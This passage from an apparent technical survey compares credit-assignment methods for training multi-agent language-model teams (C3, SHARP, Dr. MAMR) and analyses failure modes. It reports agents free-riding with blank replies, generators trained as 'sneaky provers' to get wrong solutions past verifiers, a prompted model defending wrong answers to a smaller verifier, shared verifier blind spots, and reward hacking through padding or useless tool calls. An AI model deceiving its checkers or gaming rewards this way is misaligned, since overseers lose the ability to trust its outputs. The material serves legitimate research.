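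A trainer can also keep the team's result as the only standard and estimate how changing one message would have affected it. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called C3 that does this by running the task with a different message. C3 is the only one of the 84 entries in Zhang's pool that explicitly estimates credit for single messages in this way.

C3 stops a rollout just before a message, samples $n$ versions of that message, and lets the rest of the team finish after each one. With the same number of continuations for every version, the advantage of version $j$ is

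$$\hat A_j = \hat Q_j - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k\ne j}\hat Q_k$$

where $\hat Q_j$ is the average final reward after version $j$. This is a propagated reward like MALT's, but C3 keeps drawing fresh samples from the current model and uses the averages themselves instead of labels.

Suppose a planner writes two plans for pricing the coat, and a second agent writes four answers from each.

| Plan | Correct answers | Plan's advantage | Each correct answer | Each wrong answer |
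|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: take 20% off, then 10% off the result | 3 of 4 | +0.50 | +0.33 | −1 |
| B: add the discounts | 1 of 4 | −0.50 | +1 | −0.33 |

If the trainer gave these eight results to both roles as a shared score and normalised them, every correct rollout would get +1 and every wrong one −1. Plan A would then get −1 in the rollout where the second agent made a mistake. C3 doesn't penalise the plan for that mistake, and it gives the most credit to the answer that was correct despite a bad plan.

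The tree gets eight rollouts from ten messages, because it has two plans with four answers each. Eight separate rollouts would take sixteen messages, but the trainer would see eight plans instead of two. Trying eight plans once each is probably more informative about which plans work than trying two plans four times each. The tree more clearly helps the second agent, because its answers are now compared only with other answers to the same plan.

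The compute needed grows quickly as teams get longer. Sampling four versions of a message and four continuations of each version takes 16 partial rollouts. Doing this separately for every message in a chain of ten roles would take 760 messages, compared with 10 for one ordinary rollout.

### Removing a role instead of replacing its message

Another approach, which takes less compute, is to remove one agent and check whether the result changes. In the two-role version of *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), a thinker writes notes and a solver answers. The solver also answers alone, and the thinker's credit is the team's score minus the solver's solo score. Eight rollouts need eight extra answers, for a total of 24 messages.

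If the solver gets the coat right half the time on its own, plan A earns 0.75 − 0.5 = +0.25 on average and plan B earns −0.25. The gap between the plans is still 0.5. As with Tracelift's uplift, subtracting the group's average cancels the solo score anyway, and sampling a new solo answer for each rollout adds noise.

Chen and colleagues also note that removing an agent shifts the credit of every version of its message by the same amount, so the versions keep the same order. But the shift matters when a trainer compares credit between roles, because it can differ from role to role.

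A trained network could predict the effect of a message without reruns, but the prediction may be poor. C3 ranked alternative plans using four continuations of each, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with a ranking from 16 fresh continuations. The ranking from a network trained on the same rollouts had a correlation of 0.29. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) recommends calling such predictions proxy estimates unless someone has checked them against real reruns. It lists C3 among the methods that usually don't rerun the workflow, which doesn't match the current version of the C3 paper.

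### Does C3 train a better team?

The C3 experiment meets more of the conditions for a fair test than the other experiments. Every team has two roles, starts from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and gets eight rollouts per question. MAGRPO gives every message in a rollout the same normalised score, and MAPPO uses a trained network to predict values. The table shows percentage accuracy, averaged over five training runs, with answers limited to 512 tokens.

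| Method | MATH500 | AIME 2025 | CMATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 69.3 | 3.3 | 95.3 | 92.9 |
| MAGRPO (shared score) | 74.5 | 5.3 | 96.1 | 93.4 |
| C3 | 82.8 | 8.0 | 96.3 | 93.4 |

On MATH500, role-specific rewards beat the shared score by 8.3 points, far more than the variation between runs (standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.6). The two methods scored about the same on CMATH and GSM8K, perhaps because the model already solved nearly every problem. AIME has only 30 problems, so its results are weaker evidence.

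The short token limit may have enlarged the lead, if training with C3 led the team to finish within it. With a limit of 2,048 tokens and one training run per method, C3 improved on the starting model by 2.3 points across four benchmarks, and MAPPO improved on it by 1.2. MAGRPO's training broke down late in that setting, so it doesn't provide a clean comparison with a shared score. The experiment also changes both how rollouts are arranged and how credit is assigned, so it can't show which change helped.

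Alternative messages are harder to rank reliably in longer teams. Chen and colleagues split each message's continuations into two halves and checked whether both halves ranked the alternative messages in the same order. For the first message, the correlation was 0.64 in a chain of two roles, 0.16 in a chain of three and 0.01 in a chain of ten. It was 0.46 in a workflow with four turns, so length isn't the only factor. In the chain of ten, the first role's message made almost no difference to the final answer. By the paper's variance figures, matching the two-role chain's reliability there would take roughly 200 continuations per alternative message instead of four.

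C3 also needs a record of everything the agents read, including search results and stored memories. Restoring that text doesn't undo a sent email or a change to a live database.

### Shapley values in name

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents SHARP, which trains a planner and several workers that use tools. Each role's reward is a weighted sum of scores for the shared result, valid tool calls and the role's own contribution. The paper bases the contribution score on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what a member adds to every possible smaller team.

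For ten workers, the exact rule requires the outcomes of 1,024 possible teams. SHARP instead makes ten comparisons, each between the full team and the team with one worker masked out. This shortcut can give quite different results from the exact rule, even with two workers.

| Situation | Credit to each worker in SHARP | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|
| Either worker's finding is enough | 0 | 1/2 |
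| The team needs both findings | 1 | 1/2 |

Two workers who confirm each other's finding get no credit for it. The planner's contribution score is the average of its workers' positive credits, so that score is higher for a plan in which every worker is indispensable than for one with a backup. This conflicts with the aim of building a team that can survive a worker's mistake, although the shared part of the reward still favours plans that succeed.

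On MuSiQue, the 8-billion-parameter team scored 47.00 without contribution scores, 47.60 when only the planner had one, 48.00 when only the workers did, and 50.76 with both. The paper attributes the jump to better coordination between the roles. MATPO, a separate method in the main comparison, also scored 47.00. If the baseline is MATPO, the ablation may have changed more than the contribution scores. SHARP also needs masked comparisons in addition to its ordinary rollouts. It led MATPO by an average of 1.75 points across four benchmarks, and by only 0.19 on one of them.

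After training, removing a worker turned success into failure for 13.0% of workers and failure into success for 4.4%. The other 83% had a contribution score of zero. Some were probably useless, some had a colleague who found the same thing, and some belonged to teams that would have failed anyway, but the score doesn't distinguish these cases.

### The comparisons side by side

The strongest evidence comes from C3, which favours rewarding each role for its contribution to the team's result over giving every role the same reward, at least in a team of two. C3 doesn't test rewards based on local standards, such as whether a critique is true. Only Qiu and colleagues trained a team on local rewards alone, and they don't define those rewards, so it is still unknown whether a shared reward works better than well-designed local ones.

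| Comparison | Setting | Winner | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues: joint or local rewards | writing, 150 prompts | joint, 98.7% to 94.0% | local rewards undefined, no repeated runs reported |
| *UnityMAS-O*: final score or score changes | search and programming | none | each rule has a different workflow |
| Liu and colleagues: team score with or without a turn-level return | three-agent search, 200 questions | unclear, +0.5 or −2.5 points | one training run per version |
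| Chen and colleagues: shared score or measured contribution | two-role maths team | contribution, 82.8% to 74.5% on MATH500 | large gain on one benchmark, short token limit |
| *Who Deserves the Reward?*: shared score with or without contribution scores | planner and workers, MuSiQue | with contribution scores, 50.76 to 47.00 | extra comparisons in training, baseline may differ in other ways |

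## How do trained specialists go wrong under each kind of reward?

The comparisons in the previous section mostly measured accuracy, which can improve even while one member of a team stops working or the generator learns which mistakes the verifier tends to miss. Researchers have measured some of these faults well and others hardly at all.

### Free-riding under a shared reward

When a rollout succeeds, a shared reward gives a blank message the same credit as the message that solved the problem. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies the effect of this in ReMA, an earlier system in which two roles share one set of weights. A planner sets out the approach and monitors progress, and a reasoner is supposed to do the calculations.

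One of their problems is to count the ways to arrange the letters of "ELLIPSE". The correct answer is 1,260. The planner accounts for the repeated L but misses the second E, and calculates 2,520 itself. The reasoner replies with a blank message and then submits 2,520.

To measure how much a message matters, Zhang and colleagues block the model's attention to that message and compare its predictions for the next message with and without the block. If the predictions barely change, the message had little influence. A reasoner that copies the planner scores low on this test, because the model can still read the planner's message when the copy is blocked.

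Before ReMA training, both roles had substantial influence. During training, the reasoner's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 75.0% to 74.4%, or three problems, so the reasoner's loss of influence is much clearer than any harm to accuracy on that benchmark.

This is a little surprising, because a shared reward doesn't favour idleness on average. Suppose the team succeeds 70% of the time when the reasoner works and 60% when it sends blanks. Sending blanks therefore yields a lower average reward, and training should discourage it given enough rollouts. But the gap reaches twice its standard error only after about 180 rollouts of each kind, so a small bias elsewhere in the method can easily outweigh it.

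Zhang and colleagues think ReMA has such a bias because it divides each turn's update by the number of turns in the rollout. If a success has an advantage of +1, each turn gets +1/2 in a two-turn rollout and +1/4 in a four-turn one, so training reinforces short successes more strongly. Rollouts with a lazy agent did have fewer turns in the first 20 training steps.

The paper also claims that the division penalises short failures less than long ones, but it actually penalises them more. With an advantage of −1, each turn gets −1/2 in the short rollout and −1/4 in the long one. The division therefore favours short successes and long failures, and it encourages laziness only if lazy rollouts succeed often enough.

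Their remedy, Dr. MAMR, drops the division and adds two rewards. The first is for influence, averaged over similar messages from different rollouts. The second is for restarts, in which the reasoner discards its earlier work and starts again. A restart earns this reward if hiding the earlier work makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely. The table gives average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen2.5.

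| Parameters | Untrained team | Single agent, GRPO | ReMA | Dr. MAMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 30.6 | 45.7 | 42.6 | 48.1 |
| 7 billion | 50.2 | 55.1 | 52.0 | 58.4 |
| 14 billion | 55.4 | 58.1 | 57.2 | 62.5 |

At every model size, ReMA did worse than a single agent trained alone, and Dr. MAMR did better. In the 7-billion-parameter run, the influence of both roles rose throughout training. On the four benchmarks in the ablation, the full method averaged 50.0%, compared with 43.6% without the influence reward, 45.0% with the division put back and 47.2% without restarts. Two of those benchmarks have 40 problems or fewer, so the ranking of the three reduced versions is uncertain. Before reinforcement learning, the model also learned to restart by training on examples that GPT-4o had helped to write, which may account for some of the gain.

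The influence reward can favor a wrong message if it is influential. In the "ELLIPSE" example, the planner's incorrect 2,520 was probably the most influential message in the conversation. The influence reward has a tenth of the weight of the final result, which should limit the damage. The sign in the printed formula is reversed. If a message raises the log-probability of the next one from −52 to −40, the formula gives −12, and adding that to the advantage would discourage influential messages. The code presumably uses the opposite sign, since influence rose.

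Hiding an agent's message to estimate its credit also puts the model in a situation it wouldn't otherwise meet, which can bias the estimate. Chen and colleagues prove that this bias is at most the range of values a later agent's situation can have, multiplied by the distance between what that agent sees with and without the message. That distance can be large in a team where every agent reads everything.

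Laziness doesn't always come from training. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) tested prompted models that believed they were working in a group, but no agents exchanged messages. It reports that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro became much less accurate, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no loafing. A trainer who finds a lazy agent should check whether it was lazy before training.

Reinforcement learning may also have little effect on teamwork. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) gives results for 13 models, including 11 with results for RLOO, a policy-gradient method. RLOO changed team success by less than one percentage point in all 11, while supervised fine-tuning changed it by between −20.1 and +63.9 points. One possible reason for RLOO's small effect is that a team that never succeeds gives a policy-gradient method nothing to reinforce. Command R7B, for example,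 started with a team success rate of 0.0% and stayed there under RLOO.

### When the generator and verifier share blind spots

A verifier can be good at finding errors in general and still miss the ones its own generator makes. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) calls this blind-spot alignment. It matters most when a system relies on repeated checks for safety. Suppose a verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers. Three independent checks would let through only 0.8% of them, but if the verifier accepts the same 20% every time, three checks still let through 20%.

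There is good evidence that errors become harder to catch as the generator improves. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on verifier errors, cites a verifier that judges answers without seeing the known correct answer. It rejected 68% of a weak generator's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong generator's. If the weak generator is wrong 60 times in 100 and the strong one 20 times, the verifier lets through about 19 errors from the weak generator and 17 from the strong one. The user therefore receives almost as many errors from the strong generator, even though it makes a third as many.

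The same verifier also rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. A generator trained on its judgments would often lose reward for correctly solving the problems it most needs to learn to solve.

These figures come from fixed sets of answers, so they don't show whether a generator and a verifier that train together gradually come to accept the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* suggests that fixed tests may understate how often a generator finds errors that the verifier accepts, and notes that nobody has measured this directly during reinforcement learning.

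*RL Tango* is the closest case described so far, and its verifier got better at finding errors while training alongside its generator. But the test used a fixed set of solutions from other models, so it doesn't rule out that the verifier misses its own generator's mistakes. The verifier was also rewarded for matching the known answer, so it would lose reward by accepting a mistake they shared. The risk of accepting shared mistakes should be greater in a system like *SAGE*, whose critic isn't rewarded for being right.

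The kind of error also matters. According to *Checking the Checkers*, random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that the generator can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse. Systematic errors that it can't trigger do less harm. They either reduce accuracy gradually or have a limited effect.

One remedy is to use several verifiers with different blind spots. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) tested this in an artificial setting where a single verifier accepted 76% of wrong answers, most of them in a region where it could not detect errors. Using four verifiers with separate blind regions, and rejecting an answer if any of them rejected it, reduced this to 40%. The share of errors that persisted in what users received fell from 25% to 14%, but each question required four checks. Having a perfect checker review a random 40% of answers lowered that share only to 22%,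 because most of those checks went to answers that the original verifier already judged well.

When the system in this experiment learned from outputs that its own verifier had accepted, its error rate settled at 30%, below the 33% of a system that didn't learn. The expected spiral, in which accepted mistakes lead to more mistakes, did not appear. However, *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* states that the experiment, which builds in the blind spots by design, doesn't show how large the effect is in practice.

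Another remedy is to train the verifier on a signal that doesn't come from a model's judgment. Zhang's survey points to CriticLean, which trains a critic on whether a formal proof passes the Lean proof checker. A false step fails the check however persuasive it sounds, but this method works only for claims that can be stated formally.

### Rewarding a generator for being believed

A generator whose reward depends on the verifier's approval can increase that reward by being right or by being more convincing. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, studied this at OpenAI with school-level maths problems. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a smaller verifier scores how likely each one is to be correct.

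In one experiment, the prover's only reward was the verifier's score. In each round, the prover trained until its accuracy fell below 20%, and the verifier then trained on the solutions that had fooled it. Later rounds generally took longer to reach that point, and with some verifiers the prover's accuracy eventually stayed above the threshold for the full 8,000 training steps. An untrained verifier of this kind is therefore easy to exploit, but training it on the exploits makes it harder to fool.

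The main method gives the prover two roles with opposite aims. A helpful prover should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts. A sneaky prover should write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. The two share weights, and the prompt sets the role. The reward depends on the verifier's score relative to the average for solutions to the same problem in the same role:

| Solution | Reward when helpful | Reward when sneaky |
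|---|---|---|
| correct, score 0.6 above average | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| wrong, score 0.6 above average | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| correct or wrong, score below average | −1 | −1 |

A helpful prover therefore gets a lower reward for a correct solution that looks doubtful than for a wrong one that looks good. Kirchner and colleagues chose this rule after they tried one that put correctness first and found that the verifier's progress became erratic. They suspect that the two provers soon wrote in different styles under the earlier rule, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the maths.

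Each round starts with a fresh verifier, which learns from solutions by the original prover and by the provers of earlier rounds. The prover then trains against it. In later rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier. Verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute resisted every attack after the first round, at least for 8,000 steps. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute remained vulnerable for several rounds.

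The purpose was to make solutions easier for people to check. Contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. When training rewarded only correct answers, the contractors became slower and less accurate at judging the prover's solutions. With the two-role game, they became faster and more accurate over the rounds. By the end, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and more often correct. However, the contractors got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors. Kirchner and colleagues warn that this last result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

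Training the prover to write readable solutions made it less accurate. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report 2024 scores of about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only to be correct. They remove this trade-off by splitting the job between a solver, which learns to answer correctly, and a translator, which rewrites the solution so that a small verifier can check it. The translator must keep the solver's answer.

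With a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, the solver scored 57.0% and the translator 56.9%. A prover trained with roughly the 2024 method scored 22.3%. That gap is much wider than in the original work, so the comparison may overstate the new method's advantage. Kim and Lee point out that their prover could not reason before writing its proof. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check, which was the goal of the original work.

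In Kim and Lee's setup, the translator must keep the solver's answer, even though the solver was wrong 43% of the time. Their reward only partly discourages the translator from arguing well for a false answer. When the solver is wrong, a translation that keeps its answer and scores above the group's average loses more reward the more convincing it is. But one that scores at or below average gets −2, which is worse than any above-average translation can get with their four samples per problem. The translator therefore gains by making a false answer look slightly more convincing than average. Computing this reward also requires the correct answer during training.

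Prompting a model to deceive seems much less effective than training it to. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended a wrong answer to hard science questions for up to 12 rounds, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as verifier, decided whether to accept it. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs. When the instructions also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18, an increase that could be due to chance. The prompted and trained cases involve different tasks, but a low acceptance rate against a prompted deceiver is poor evidence that a verifier is safe against a generator trained for thousands of steps to find what it accepts.

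### Doing another role's job

An outcome reward for a right answer is the same whichever agent works it out, so it gives an agent no reason to stay in its role. In the "ELLIPSE" example, the planner did the calculation and the reasoner did nothing. The planner was both too dominant and out of its role, but an accuracy score would have shown only that the answer was wrong.

Clearer prompts helped a little. Zhang and colleagues told the trained planner to leave the final calculation to the reasoner, and told the reasoner never to send a blank or trivial reply. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 74.4% to 75.6%, a gain of six problems. The gap in influence between the two agents narrowed, but the reasoner still had less influence than before training.

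Caddie's critic also drifted towards doing other agents' work on maths problems, and so did Moonshot's orchestrator when it was trained only on results. This happened because the reward favoured it or at least didn't discourage it.

When two roles share weights, training one can also interfere with the other. In the prover-verifier game, the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, as the sneaky prover became good at writing wrong solutions. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that shared weights may be the cause. If so, practice at deceiving the verifier made the model worse at the honest role. They trained sneaky provers with separate weights to attack the verifier, but don't report a separately trained helpful prover for comparison.

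Training can also keep an agent within its role. Kim and Lee gave a fixed penalty of −2 to any translation that changed the solver's answer, and the trained translator kept the answer 99.8% of the time on 1,024 test problems. This rule was easy to enforce because a program can compare two answers. Deciding whether a planner has planned too much, or whether a critic's hint amounts to a solution, takes judgement. Most of the training experiments described so far don't count such cases.

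A count would require a definition of each role and a sample of messages from before and after training. Accuracy can't replace the count, because a team may well score higher when its strongest role takes over.

### Gaming a role's own score

Scoring each role separately removes one reason to free-ride but gives each role its own reward to exploit. Besides message padding, Zhang's survey lists redundant tool calls, which agents make when each successful call earns a reward. It states that researchers have directly measured at least two of the five failures it lists, but it doesn't specify which, and it gives no rates for padding or redundant calls.

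An agent's messages can grow longer even when no judge scores them, so length alone doesn't prove that the agent is trying to please a judge. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a prover only for correct answers, its solutions grew longer, and it began to solve each problem in several ways. After about 8,000 steps, accuracy dropped sharply because the solutions were hitting the length limit. An experiment would have to compare message lengths with and without the judge's score to show that a judge causes padding.

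The evidence that agents game turn-by-turn scores is also weaker than it appears. Zhang and colleagues tried to fix laziness in ReMA by having a 7-billion-parameter reward model score every turn, but training collapsed after 30 steps. They attribute this to reward hacking, meaning the agents raised their scores without doing better work, but they show no messages that confirm it.

The collapse may have other explanations. ReMA also collapsed without the extra scores, after 150 steps with the 7-billion-parameter model and after only 20 with the 3-billion-parameter one. The printed formula also adds the turn's score to the importance ratio instead of the advantage. The importance ratio corrects for changes in the model since it wrote the message. If the code did the same as the formula, it could have destabilised training without any gaming.

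A judge's score can help when it is a small part of the reward. Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents*, trained a single 8-billion-parameter agent to use search and other tools. Its reward was the correctness of the final answer plus 0.3 times a judge's score between 0 and 1. Adding the judge's score raised accuracy from 34.0% to 36.9% on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and from 43.5% to 45.3% on WebWalkerQA, a set of questions about websites. Accuracy rose to 43.7% and 46.2% when the agent also used the judge's written criticism to revise its work during training.

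If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the weight of 0.3 on the judge's score keeps any wrong answer's reward below any correct one's. But when every answer in a group is wrong, the weight has no effect, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four wrong answers get judge's scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Their weighted rewards run from 0.06 to 0.24. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, the same as with a weight of 1.

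On the hardest problems, the judge's score alone determines what the agent learns. This may be useful, because correctness gives no signal there, but these are also the problems where a judge is most likely to reward work that only looks good. A judge that approves nearly everything, like the untrained one in the Tracelift experiments, would cause little harm of this kind, but one with strong and mistaken preferences is more dangerous. A trainer could skip the judge's score in all-wrong groups, or leave it out of the division, and compare the results.

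Rewarding tool calls has a more obvious flaw, which is that an agent can earn reward by making useless calls. If a right answer earns 1 and every valid call earns 0.1, a failed run with ten useless calls scores as well as a correct answer with none. Zhang's survey names two systems, MATPO and Agent Lightning, that make the reward for a call depend on the outcome of the task. This removes the incentive to make useless calls in failed runs. But if the reward for a call depends only on whether the run succeeded, ten useless calls in a run that would have succeeded anyway still double its total reward, so the trainer also needs to limit the number of rewarded calls or penalize each call.
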